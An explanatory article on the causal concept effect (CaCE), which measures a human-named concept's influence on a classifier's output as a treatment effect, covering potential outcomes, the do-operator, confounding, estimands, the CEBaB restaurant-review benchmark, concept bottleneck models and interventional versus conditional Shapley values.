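# The Causal Concept Effect: Measuring a Concept's Influence on a Classifier as a Treatment Effect

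## Concepts, classifiers and treatment effects: the background

The causal concept effect (CaCE) measures how much a property that people can name, such as "there is a car in this picture", changes the output of a machine-learning classifier. Goyal, Feder and colleagues proposed it in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) as a way to explain models that are too complicated to understand by inspection. It combines two older ideas: the concept, from research on explaining models, and the treatment effect, from statistics, which is the difference that a drug or a training course makes to the people who receive it. CaCE treats the concept as the drug and the classifier's output as the patient's health.

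### Classifiers and concepts

A classifier is a function f that takes an input X, such as a photograph or a restaurant review, and returns a score for each class it can assign. If there is only one class, the output f(X) is typically a single number between 0 and 1. Training determines f, which then stays fixed, so the same photograph always gets the same score.

The classifier f receives an image as an array of pixel values, but an explanation based on individual pixels, such as the blue value of pixel 40,112, would mean little to people. Explanations can instead use concepts. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) defines a concept as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human has fixed. It can be an object in a picture or something more diffuse, like "night time". For text, *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022)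 uses four concepts in restaurant reviews (food, service, ambiance and noise), each of which can be positive, negative or unknown. Each concept is represented as a variable C with a few possible values.

A classifier scores street photographs for "bicycle", and C = 1 when a photograph contains a car and C = 0 when it does not. Bicycles and cars often appear in the same photographs, so photographs with cars tend to get higher bicycle scores. This could be because the car itself raises the score, or because cars appear where bicycles do and have no effect on the score themselves. An engineer who plans to use the classifier in a car-free town centre needs to know which explanation is right.

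The outcome here is the classifier's score, not the presence of a bicycle. Bjøru and colleagues distinguish the two because the input always causes the prediction, but it rarely makes sense to say that a photograph caused what it depicts.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians usually put such questions in terms of potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced the framework in 1923 for randomized experiments, and Donald Rubin extended it in 1974 to data from outside experiments (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*). Each unit of study has one potential outcome for each treatment it might receive. In the street scene, a unit is a particular street at a particular moment, with a camera pointed at it. The treatment is a car in view, and the outcome Y is the photograph's bicycle score. Y(1) is the score the photograph would get with the car there, and Y(0) is the score it would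 get with the car absent and everything else unchanged.

An effect compares two outcomes, so it always needs a baseline. Holland (1986) stresses in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even if that other cause is only the absence of the first. "The effect of a car" could mean a car compared with an empty kerb, or a car compared with a van in the same spot, and these two effects may well differ.

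Holland also named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, which is that nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit. A child who spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic programme cannot spend the same year on the standard one. Holland argues that even flicking a light switch and seeing the room both lit and dark shows the switch's effect only if we assume nothing else about the room changed in between. A bulb that flickers for no apparent reason would invalidate the inference.

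A classifier is a mixture of these cases. The step from photograph to score is reliable, like a light switch, since anyone with access to f can run it on two photographs and compare the results. But the camera photographed the street with the car in it, and no second photograph exists of that same moment without the car. Most of the work of measuring a concept effect goes into supplying that second photograph or finding a way to manage without it.

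The framework also restricts what can count as a treatment. Holland requires that each unit could have received either value of the treatment, so schooling can cause a test result but a student's race or gender cannot. The presence of a car in an image easily meets this requirement. Goyal and colleagues also consider the effect of the concept "male" on a classifier for "doctor", which Holland's rule would seem to forbid. But the unit here is an image rather than a person, and an image could have shown someone else. Their ideal intervention replaces the men in the image with women in the same clothes and positions.

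Another problem is that a vaguely defined treatment may have no single effect. Hernán and Robins (2020) point out in *Causal Inference* that "the effect of a heart transplant" has no single value if the patient would survive under one surgeon and die under another. The concept "contains a car" is similarly vague because it covers both a taxi filling the foreground and a hatchback at the far end of the road, which may affect a classifier differently.

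### Individual, average and conditional effects

With potential outcomes in hand, the three standard effects take one line each. For a binary treatment they are:

- individual effect of unit i: Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)
- average treatment effect: E[Y(1) − Y(0)]
- conditional average effect: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = z]

E stands for the average over a population of units, and Z for properties that the units have before treatment. If a street scene would score 0.92 with the car and 0.90 without it, the individual effect of the car on that scene is 0.02. The average effect is the mean of these differences over all the scenes. A conditional effect is the mean over only the scenes with a given value of Z, such as those photographed at night. Didelez notes in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology* that the average effect is a weighted mean of the conditional effects.

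Nobody can observe the treatment effect for one unit, but the average effect over many units can be estimated. A mean of differences equals a difference of means, so E[Y(1) − Y(0)] equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], and the two terms can be estimated from different units. Holland calls this the statistical solution to the Fundamental Problem.

An average effect can hide individual effects that cancel out. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with heart transplants in an imaginary family of twenty Greek gods. Ten would die if all of them had the operation, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six of them and save six others. Similarly, a car could raise the bicycle score in half the photographs and lower it by as much in the rest. The average effect would then be zero, even though the car changes the classifier's score in every photograph.

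Asking about one case after the fact also uses information that an average leaves out. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, and you call heads and lose. On average, calling heads is worth as much as calling tails, but because the coin landed tails, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

Writers on explanation make a related distinction between global and local explanations. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a whole class or distribution of inputs, and a local one accounts for a single output. The average effect of cars on the bicycle score is global, and the effect of one car on one photograph's score is local. Conditional effects fall in between. Goyal and colleagues prefer global explanations for judging whether a model is robust enough to deploy. They add that global explanations are much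 more prone to confusing concepts that occur together, whereas for a single image the pixels determine the output. Abraham and colleagues build their main metric on individual effects because they want to know what caused a model's output on an actual input.

### Structural models and the do-operator

Potential outcomes define an effect without describing how the outcome comes about. A structural causal model does describe it, with one equation per variable that lists whatever determines that variable. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, surveys the approach, which goes back to the path diagrams that the geneticist Sewall Wright drew in the 1920s. A small model of the street scene might look like this:

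- S = h₁(ε₁), the kind of street, busy or quiet
- C = h₂(S, ε₂), whether a car is in view
- B = h₃(S, ε₃), whether a bicycle is in view
- X = g(S, C, B, ε₄), the photograph
- Y = f(X), the bicycle score

The ε terms, which are independent of one another here, stand for everything the model leaves unexplained, such as the weather, the camera angle and chance. Goyal and colleagues use a coarser version, in which a single function produces all the concepts at once and g turns them into an image.

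The equations for S, C, B and X make up the data-generating process, and we know some of them much better than others. Anyone with access to the function f can run it. The function g, which turns a street into pixels, may be enormously complicated. It may also be simple, if someone produces the images by pasting a stock picture of a car onto existing photographs. The effect of a car can differ between these two processes, so Goyal and colleagues define the effect relative to a particular g.

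A causal graph is the same model with the formulas left out. Each variable has an arrow coming in from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation: from S to C and B, from S, C and B to X, and from X to Y. Pearl points out that the missing arrows express the model's assumptions. An arrow only allows for a direct influence, whereas a missing arrow rules one out. The graph has no arrow from C to B, which assumes that putting a car on a street neither attracts bicycles nor drives them away. This could be wrong, since parked cars block cycle lanes. The graph also has no arrow from C to Y, but that is a fact about the classifier rather than an assumption, because the classifier receives only the photograph.

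Pearl's do-operator represents an intervention on such a model. The intervention do(C = 1) replaces the equation for C with C = 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. Every street now has a car in view, while busy streets and bicycles are as common as before. The average score over the resulting photographs is E[Y | do(C = 1)], which equals E[Y(1)]. Subtracting E[Y | do(C = 0)] from it gives the average treatment effect, which is called CaCE when the treatment is a concept and the outcome is a model's output.

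Selecting photographs is a different operation. E[Y | C = 1] is the average score of the photographs that happen to contain a car, and those come disproportionately from busy streets. In this model the two quantities differ only in how they weight the kinds of street:

- seeing: E[Y | C = 1] = Σₛ E[Y | C = 1, S = s] · P(S = s | C = 1)
- doing: E[Y | do(C = 1)] = Σₛ E[Y | C = 1, S = s] · P(S = s)

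Goyal and colleagues illustrate the do-operator by editing the cars out of every photograph. If the score does not depend on cars at all, this edit leaves the scores unchanged, so the effect is zero. Photographs with cars will still have a higher average score than photographs without them, because they come from busier streets and contain more bicycles.

More data of the same kind would not close that gap. Pearl argues that a probability distribution describes how variables are associated under the conditions that produced it, and that the laws of probability do not determine what happens when someone changes those conditions. That information has to come from a causal assumption, such as a missing arrow in a causal diagram.

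### Confounders, mediators and colliders

The kind of street is a confounder in this scene because it influences both whether a car is present and the bicycles in the photograph, to which the classifier responds. Comparing busy streets only with busy streets, and quiet streets only with quiet ones, removes the distortion, provided the kind of street is the only thing that influences both cars and bicycles.

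A mediator is a concept through which another concept affects the input and therefore the output. If the concept of interest is "cycle lane" instead of "car", "bicycle" is a mediator. A painted lane changes the photograph directly, but on a real street it also brings bicycles, which raise the score. Comparing only photographs with the same number of bicycles would now be a mistake for anyone who wants the lane's full effect, because it leaves out the part that comes through the bicycles.

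Correlations alone cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator. Pearl shows that defining a confounder as any variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome, as people sometimes do, wrongly includes mediators. Which variables to adjust for depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph.

A collider is a variable that two others both influence. One example is the concept "contains a vehicle", which holds whenever a photograph has a car or a bicycle in it. Suppose cars and bicycles appear independently on quiet streets, and someone builds a dataset of quiet streets but discards the photographs without a vehicle. Every remaining photograph without a car must contain a bicycle, so cars and bicycles are negatively correlated in the dataset. A bicycle classifier that ignores cars will therefore give lower scores, on average, to photographs with cars. Pearl describes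 the same effect with two fair coins, whose results become dependent once a witness reports that at least one came up tails.

Didelez traces most structural bias in causal studies to unadjusted common causes and selection on common consequences. Images raise the second problem because every concept in the causal model affects the image. Goyal and colleagues note that the pixels are downstream of the concepts, so an analyst cannot isolate one concept's effect simply by holding the pixels constant.

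### Estimand, identification, estimation

A causal analysis has to settle three matters in order, starting with the estimand, which is the quantity one wants to know. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues for stating that quantity in terms that exist outside any statistical model, before choosing a method. One example of an estimand is the average change in the bicycle score when a car enters the scene, over street photographs like these. The coefficient on the car variable is instead the output of a procedure, and it may not equal any quantity of interest.

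The next step is identification, which means determining whether an unlimited amount of the available data would reveal the estimand. In Pearl's definition, a quantity is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy them and produce the same observable data also give the same value for the quantity. Suppose an analyst has a table of car labels and bicycle scores but no record of the kind of street. The table could look the same whether cars raise the score or only the other contents of busy streets do, so the effect of cars cannot be identified from it, however many rows it has.

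The remaining step is estimation, which means computing a number from finite data. An estimator can be noisy or rest on a poor statistical model, and larger samples or better models often help. Neither fixes a failure of identification, where an estimator can give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. For the street scene, that quantity would typically be the difference between photographs with cars and photographs without them.

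## What the causal concept effect measures

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is defined for a particular classifier, a concept, a process that turns concepts into inputs, and a population of inputs to average over. Researchers and software developers have used the name CaCE for several quantities that differ in one or more of these, or in the method for reducing the result to a single number.

### The definition

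In the coarser structural model that Goyal and colleagues use, noise ε_C determines all the concepts together, and then the concepts and further noise ε_X produce the input:

- (C₀, C₁, …, C_k) = h(ε_C)
- X = g(C₀, C₁, …, C_k, ε_X)

If cars and bicycles tend to share streets, that is a fact about h. The noise ε_X is independent of ε_C.

To find the effect of C₀, draw ε_C and let h produce a full set of concepts. Then overwrite C₀ with 1, leave C₁ to C_k as they are, pass everything to g along with a draw of ε_X, and run the classifier on the resulting input. The average output over many draws is E_g[f(X) | do(C₀ = 1)]. Doing the same with C₀ = 0 and subtracting gives the effect:

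CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(X) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(X) | do(C₀ = 0)]

The definition assumes that someone can change one concept without affecting the others. This is reasonable for a car and a bicycle, but less clearly so when one concept causes another, as when a cycle lane makes bicycles more likely.

In the simplest experiment by Goyal and colleagues, each picture shows one red or green bar, either horizontal or vertical. The classifier predicts the bar's orientation, and the concept is its colour. Because g is a drawing program, they could redraw every test picture in the other colour and compare the classifier's scores. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars in the training data were red, the effect of colour on the classifier's output was 0.00. For a classifier trained with 99% and 1% instead, the effect was 0.58 out of a possible 1. Colour was correlated with orientation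 in both training sets, but only the second classifier learned to use it.

### Reducing a vector to a number

A classifier with several classes returns a score for each, so CaCE is a vector with one entry per class. If the scores are probabilities, they add up to 1 before and after the intervention, so the entries of CaCE add up to 0. With two classes, the entries are equal in size and opposite in sign, so one is enough. With more classes, anyone who wants a single number has to choose how to derive it from the vector.

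*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020), a paper on explaining text classifiers, gives an example with three classes. The model's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the original text and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for the changed one, so the effect of the change is (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3). Feder, Oved and colleagues sum the absolute values to get 0.6. Other conventions give different results for the same pair of texts. For example, the function *torch_concepts.nn.functional.cace_score* in the PyTorch Concepts software library keeps a separate absolute value for each class.

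| How to report the effect | Result | Who does this |
|---|---|---|
| Signed entry for one class (here the third) | +0.3 | Goyal and colleagues, for two classes |
| Sum of absolute entries | 0.6 | Feder and colleagues |
| Mean of absolute entries | 0.2 | Goyal and colleagues, for ten classes |
| Absolute entry for each class | (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) | PyTorch Concepts |
| Change in the most probable class | none | Abraham and colleagues, in a summary table |

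Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, so the result doesn't show whether cars raise or lower the bicycle score. The maximum possible mean also falls as the number of classes grows, because the absolute differences between two probability vectors sum to at most 2. With ten classes, the mean cannot exceed 0.2. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers on coloured handwritten digits, and in the dataset where colour was most closely associated with the digit, the effect of colour was 0.094, nearly half the maximum.

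### Probabilities, logits and predicted labels

The outcome can also be something other than a probability, commonly the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Rises from 0.50 to 0.52 and from 0.97 to 0.99 are both 0.02 in probability, but they are 0.08 and 1.12 in logits.

Choosing between probabilities and logits can reverse the sign of an average effect. Suppose adding a car raises the bicycle score from 0.50 to 0.60 in half the photographs and lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 in the rest. The average effect is +0.03 in probability and about −0.62 in logits, and both numbers are correct because they measure different quantities.

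For models with many classes, "logits" usually means the raw scores before the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a concept that raises all the scores equally changes the scores but not the probabilities.

Papers are not always consistent about the scale. Abraham and colleagues say that their classifier outputs a probability vector, but they describe their benchmark's reference values as differences between logits. For the more recent benchmark *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) state that both the average and the individual effect are vectors of changes in softmax probabilities.

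A third option is the predicted label, meaning the class with the highest score. This suits ordered classes such as star ratings, because the effect is then measured in stars. But it misses any change that doesn't alter the top class. In the three-class example, the predicted label stayed the same even though the third class gained 0.3. The label also exaggerates small changes near a boundary, where moving a probability from 0.49 to 0.51 can flip it.

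### Concepts with more than two values

Because an effect always needs a baseline, CaCE for a concept with more than two values is a function of a change from c to c′:

CaCE(c → c′) = E_g[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E_g[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Abraham and colleagues computed these effects for BERT, a pretrained language model, after training it further to predict star ratings from restaurant reviews. Each concept has three possible values, including "unknown" when the review does not say, so there are three pairs to compare. The first three columns of numbers show the average change in predicted rating for each pair, in stars, and the last shows the mean of the three absolute values.

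| Concept | Negative to positive | Negative to unknown | Positive to unknown | Mean absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.00 | −0.82 | 1.24 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.79 | −0.50 | 0.85 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.44 | −0.23 | 0.47 |

The changes from negative to unknown and from unknown to positive would add up to the direct change from negative to positive if every average covered the same reviews. For food, they add up to 1.00 + 0.82 = 1.82, while the direct change is 1.90. The totals differ because each column averages over a different set of edited reviews. The benchmark contains 898 pairs that differ between negative and positive food, and 1,316 that differ between negative and unknown. Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by generating both versions of every text, whatever the concept's original value.

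Goyal and colleagues also give a formula that summarises the effect of a concept with N values in one number. It adds up N − 1 differences, one for each alternative value, but mistakenly divides by N instead of N − 1. When N = 2, the printed formula therefore gives half of the binary CaCE. Dividing by N would be right only if the average included the comparison of a value with itself, which is always zero. For the coloured digits, which have 13 possible colours, the formula gives 12/13 of the correct average, or about 8% too little. This hardly matters for comparing an estimate with a true value when both use the formula, but it would distort a comparison between concepts with different numbers of values.

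Such summaries can also hide effects because positive and negative values cancel. If changing a bar from red to green raises a score by 0.2 and changing it from red to blue lowers it by 0.2, the plain average is zero. Abraham and colleagues therefore define an absolute causal concept effect, which averages the absolute value of CaCE over all pairs of values. The last column of the table shows this average for the star ratings.

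They connect the individual, average and absolute effects to three questions about a restaurant review:

- **Individual effect:** a diner had good food and wrote a review. How would the model's output change if the food had been bad?
- **Average effect:** how much would the same change in food quality alter the output across all dining experiences?
- **Absolute effect:** how large is the influence of food quality on the output, regardless of which values we compare?

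The absolute effect averages over reviews before taking absolute values, so opposite effects on different reviews can still cancel out, as they can in CaCE.

### Which inputs the average covers

The average effect also depends on which images it is averaged over. Goyal and colleagues let the user choose any distribution of images that fits the outputs they want to explain, even one that differs from the classifier's training data. Someone investigating errors could average over only the misclassified images. The effect of cars on the same classifier can therefore differ between photographs of town centres and photographs of motorways.

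The class-conditional version of CaCE restricts the average to inputs whose true class L is l:

E_g[f(X) | do(C = 1), L = l] − E_g[f(X) | do(C = 0), L = l]

Suppose a car raises the bicycle score by 0.10 in photographs with a bicycle and by 0.30 in photographs without one. If a fifth of the photographs contain a bicycle, the overall effect is 0.26, which mostly reflects the photographs without one. The class-conditional effects show that cars mainly cause false alarms.

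Classes play two roles. The condition L = l selects the inputs, and the entries of the output vector show which class scores change. With ten classes there are a hundred combinations, such as the effect of colour on the score for "7" among pictures of a 3.

Class-conditional effects are easiest to interpret when changing the concept cannot change the true class. For example, adding a car to a photograph does not add a bicycle. A cycle lane, however, can attract bicycles, so adding one can change which streets contain a bicycle. The difference in scores between bicycle-containing streets with and without the lane would then partly reflect other differences between those streets.

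### Which process produces the inputs

The subscript g in the definition matters even for a classifier that responds only to visible bicycles. If someone pastes a car into an empty corner of every photograph, the bicycle scores do not change, and the effect is zero. If a real car parks on the street before the camera takes the picture, it may hide a bicycle. If this happens in one scene out of ten and lowers the score there from 0.9 to 0.1, the average effect is −0.08.

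A classifier can also show an effect for pasted cars that it doesn't show for photographed ones. A pasted car may have hard edges and no shadow, and the classifier could respond to those features.

Goyal and colleagues used pasting in one experiment because it gave them full control over g. They cut an object, such as a dog, out of one photograph and pasted it onto pictures of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same position. They chose these two classes because they are easy to confuse, and with classes that were easier to tell apart, the classifier tended not to use the object. When 99% of the bathroom pictures and 1% of the shower pictures in training contained the object, its effect on the bathroom score was 0.694. This figure applies only to that cut-out in that position, and a different image of the same kind of object, placed elsewhere, might have a smaller effect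 or none.

For text, Toker and colleagues make g explicit by building it themselves. They write equations that determine each concept from its causes and random noise. A language model then turns the concepts, a template and a description of the author into a text, such as a CV. With the template and description fixed and the language model's randomness switched off, changing a concept yields exactly one new text. Unlike the intervention in Goyal and colleagues' definition, the change also affects any concepts further down the causal graph. The resulting effects are exact for this process, but Toker and colleagues call the new texts "silver" rather than "gold" because the process and its texts are synthetic. How well the effects apply to CVs that people write depends on how closely the process resembles the way people write them.

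### Setting a concept in the world, the input or the model

An analyst can intervene before the input exists, on the input itself, or inside the model. To write these down, split the classifier into two parts, f(X) = t(φ(X)). The first part φ turns the input into an internal representation, which is a list of numbers, and t computes the output from it. The average output after setting the concept to c′ is then one of these:

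- in the world: E[t(φ(g(c′, C₁, …, C_k, ε_X)))]
- in the input: E[t(φ(edit(X, c′)))]
- in the representation: E[t(edit(φ(X), c′))]

To get an effect from each expression, we subtract the same expression with c in place of c′. The world and input effects are guaranteed to agree if the edited input is exactly what g would have produced. The input and representation effects are guaranteed to agree if the edited representation is exactly what φ would compute from the edited input. Neither condition holds automatically, so the three effects are separate estimands, and a good estimate of one can be a poor estimate of another.

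Bjøru and colleagues build part of this distinction into their framework, which has separate components for the causal relations among concepts, the mapping from concepts to inputs, and the classifier. They warn readers to interpret an explanation in the context in which it was generated. For example, a reader who imagines a car arriving on a street will misread an effect measured by pasting cars into images.

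In CEBaB, the restaurant benchmark, changing the world and changing the input are close but not the same. Abraham and colleagues define the effect for a change in the dining experience, which is a change in the world, but they measured it by asking crowdworkers to edit the review so that it read as if, say, the service had been bad. Toker and colleagues object that such edits only approximate what the diner would have written. A diner with a rude waiter might have written a longer review, or complained about the food as well.

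Some concepts remain in a text after a simple edit. Feder and colleagues discuss news articles about a politician. If the politician's name is deleted, a classifier could probably still infer who the article is about from the rest of the text. Deleting the name therefore measures the effect of the name, which is only part of the concept.

Their own method, CausaLM, intervenes on the representation instead. They continue training BERT with an extra task that penalises it whenever its representation reveals the concept, and another task that makes it retain a related concept. The new representation φ^C should be the same for two texts that differ only in whether they contain C. They then compare the average output with each representation:

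‖E_g[t(φ(X))] − E_g[t(φ^C(X))]‖₁

The bars stand for the sum of the entries' absolute values. Feder and colleagues call this quantity the textual representation-based average treatment effect (TReATE), a separate name because it differs from CaCE in both where the intervention is made and what it does. CaCE measures the effect of changing a concept from one value to another, such as hair from blond to black, whereas TReATE measures the effect of removing the information about the concept.

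The star ratings above show how much this can matter, even when people remove the concept by editing the text. Replacing bad food with good food raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars, but removing the mention of bad food raised it by only 1.00. Removing praise for the food lowered it by 0.82. If half the reviews praised the food and half criticised it, removing all mention of food would raise the average rating by only about 0.09 stars, even though food is the most influential of the four concepts.

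The comparison may also involve two classifiers, since the method, as Abraham and colleagues describe it, trains a new classifier on top of φ^C. Some of the difference in output could then come from the retraining, whereas CaCE keeps f fixed.

Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes a more local intervention for studying how texts affect people. He takes pairs of texts that differ mainly in one concept, such as a respectful tone, and finds the few directions in a model's representation along which the pairs differ most. The treatment is a movement along those directions. Sood says the effect is specific to the chosen model and directions, not a universal effect of respectful tone. He also includes tests for whether a concept has a clean set of directions at all.

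Concept bottleneck models make it easy to intervene on the representation. They first predict a score for each concept and then compute the output from those scores, so anyone can overwrite a score and rerun the last step. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts this approach with CaCE. The bottleneck approach assumes that the concept scores are enough to compute the prediction, and it trains a new model on that assumption. The measured effects therefore describe the new model, and they apply to an existing classifier only if both models respond to the concepts in the same way.

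The name CaCE is also used for interventions inside a model. The PyTorch Concepts function *torch_concepts.nn.compute_cace* sets a concept inside a bottleneck model to 1 and then to 0, and returns the average signed difference in the target, without changing the input photograph or text.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that these models typically split a concept with k values into k yes-or-no concepts. Switching on "food: positive" while leaving "food: negative" on would describe a concept value that does not exist. The function in PyTorch Concepts avoids this by letting the user set the probabilities of all the values together. In most of these models, setting one concept leaves the other concepts' scores unchanged, but in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) it also changes the concepts that depend on the one being set.

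Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, state that they measure the effects of the model's own concepts on its output and make no claim about inputs. One of their experiments shows how much changing a concept inside the model can differ from changing the input. They used a standard bottleneck model that classifies 200 species of birds using 112 visual attributes, such as a yellow belly. It predicted the attributes with 97.7% accuracy. They set each attribute to absent in turn and recorded how much the output changed. On average, 58.4% of the total change came from attributes that the labels already marked as absent. Editing the photographs would have given a very different result, because removing a yellow belly from a bird that has none doesn't change the photograph and so doesn't change the output.

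## Effects on the model versus effects in the world

Changing a concept can affect two outcomes. One is the model's output f(X), which CaCE measures. The other is the true outcome that the model tries to predict, such as the number of stars that readers give a review. From here on, Y stands for that true outcome, so the same intervention has two effects:

- on the model: E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]
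- in the world: E[Y | do(C = c′)] − E[Y | do(C = c)]

A concept's effect on a model and its effect in the world don't determine each other. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, imagine a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how long they studied. Giving a student a few extra points raises the estimate, but it doesn't change how long the student studied. This isn't a flaw in the model, since grades are good evidence of study time even though they are an effect of it rather than a cause.

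A model may also respond to a concept that is linked to the outcome only in its training data. For example, some of the classifiers that Goyal and colleagues trained to predict the orientation of coloured bars relied on colour, although repainting a bar does not change its orientation.

Conversely, a model can ignore a real cause. If noisy restaurants nearly always have slow service, a model can predict low ratings from the slow service alone, even if noise leads diners to give lower ratings.

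The two effects can even seem to point in opposite directions. Zhao and Hastie recount a case in which a model trained on pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma, because of a policy of sending them straight to intensive care. The prediction may well be accurate while that policy lasts, but a hospital that used it to decide who needs intensive care could turn away high-risk patients.

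### The same kind of edit, rated by readers and by a model

The restaurant benchmark CEBaB makes it possible to estimate both effects. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. They had crowdworkers rewrite the reviews to express a positive opinion, a negative opinion or no opinion of one of the four aspects, while keeping everything else the same. This brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each text for every aspect, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, at least three of the five labels matched the intended change. For 88% of the texts, at least three raters agreed on the number of stars.

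An edit pair is two versions of a review that differ in the label of only one aspect. One reviewer wrote that the food was average but the service terrible, and raters gave the review two stars. When a worker changed "average" to "above average", the rating rose to three. The mean of such changes estimates the effect on readers' ratings. Running a classifier on the edit pairs gives the effect on the model. Abraham and colleagues trained their classifier, BERT, on 1,755 texts, with only one version of each review so that BERT could not learn the effects by comparing versions.

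| Change from negative to positive | Human ratings (stars) | BERT (stars) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.34 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The aspects are in the same order in both columns, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. But BERT's response to service is 45% larger than the readers'. Perhaps rude waiters and bad meals often appear in the same reviews, so BERT learned to treat bad service partly as a sign of bad food.

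The table can't establish this, because the two columns cover different samples. The human averages use the whole dataset, while the BERT averages presumably use only reviews held out from training. Abraham and colleagues put every review with a disputed label, along with all its other versions, into the training set, so the held-out reviews are the clearer cases.

The choice of review pairs can change the measured effect a lot. In the human ratings, going from bad service to no mention of service adds 0.91 stars, and going from no mention to good service adds 0.53, for a total of 1.44. Going directly from bad to good service adds 0.98. As in BERT's results, the totals differ because each average covers different reviews, so the selection of reviews alone can shift the result by about as much as the gap between readers and BERT. For the change from bad service to no mention, BERT's effect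 is also slightly smaller than the readers' (0.89 against 0.91), which doesn't fit the idea that BERT simply gives service too much weight.

The scale is another problem, because the BERT column uses only the most probable rating. If an edit changes the probabilities of three and four stars from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%, the predicted rating rises by one star, but the probability-weighted mean rises by only 0.2.

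The choice of scale also affects the results for human ratings. On the star scale, service and ambiance have nearly equal effects on readers. When Abraham and colleagues reduced the ratings to positive or negative, the effects were 0.25 for service and 0.14 for ambiance. A better comparison would use the same edit pairs for both columns and compare the raters' mean with BERT's probability-weighted mean.

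Some edit pairs also differ in more than they should. For one review, the edit meant to make the ambiance negative reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and the edit meant to remove any opinion of the ambiance reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Raters gave the first one star and the second five, but the pair is labeled as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown. Abraham and colleagues checked 176 cases in which the same review was edited twice with the same goal, and in most of them the two edits' ratings differed by at most one star.

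Even a perfect comparison would not show whether BERT is right about restaurants, because the raters judged only the text, not the meals. An engineer who wants to know how BERT responds to service needs BERT's column, regardless of what readers think.

### What is easier to measure in a model

Effects on a model are easier to measure than effects in the world, because an analyst can run the model f on any input, and the same input always gives the same output. Human ratings of the same text vary, and for 12% of the CEBaB texts, no three raters gave the same rating. An analyst can also change the asthma entry in a patient's record and run the model again, whereas the patient can't both have and not have asthma at the same time.

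Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish an object's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. The entered values cause the output regardless of the causal relations outside the computer, so an analyst can find the effect of changing an entry without any causal knowledge of the world.

That shortcut works when the explanation uses the model's own inputs, but a restaurant review has no separate input for service that an analyst could change. To find out what BERT would predict if the service had been bad, the analyst has to know what the review would have said, which depends on how diners write. The average effect also depends on which other concepts the reviews contain, since bad service may change the model's prediction less when the food is also terrible.

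Bjøru and colleagues require the causal model of the concepts to represent mechanisms in the real world. The classifier they explain predicts whether the person in a photograph is young. In their causal model, setting "young" to false also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, which changes the generated photograph. They used a language model to assign the direction of causation between concepts. If any of these directions is wrong, the measured effect on the classifier could be wrong too, even though the classifier is fully known.

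### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers who explain models by their input features have a long-running dispute over how far an explanation should respect the correlations in the data. It centres on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a model's output among its features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when its value becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. If S is the set of known features, there are two ways to define the expected output:

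- conditional: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
- interventional: E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The conditional version fills in the unknown features from cases that share the known values. The interventional version fills them in from all cases.

Janzing and colleagues compare conditional and interventional Shapley values on the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always have the same value. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, which is 1/2 above average. The conditional version gives each feature a credit of 1/4, because learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1. The interventional version gives 1/2 to the first feature and nothing to the second. They conclude that the interventional version is right, since changing x₂ never changes the output.

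The usual objection is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) in this example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland argued that this can give implausibly large values to highly correlated features. Training also does little to determine how a model behaves on such inputs, so we may learn little from its output there about its normal behaviour.

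Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know how the bank's model reached its decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about any particular model and wants an explanation that is true to the data.

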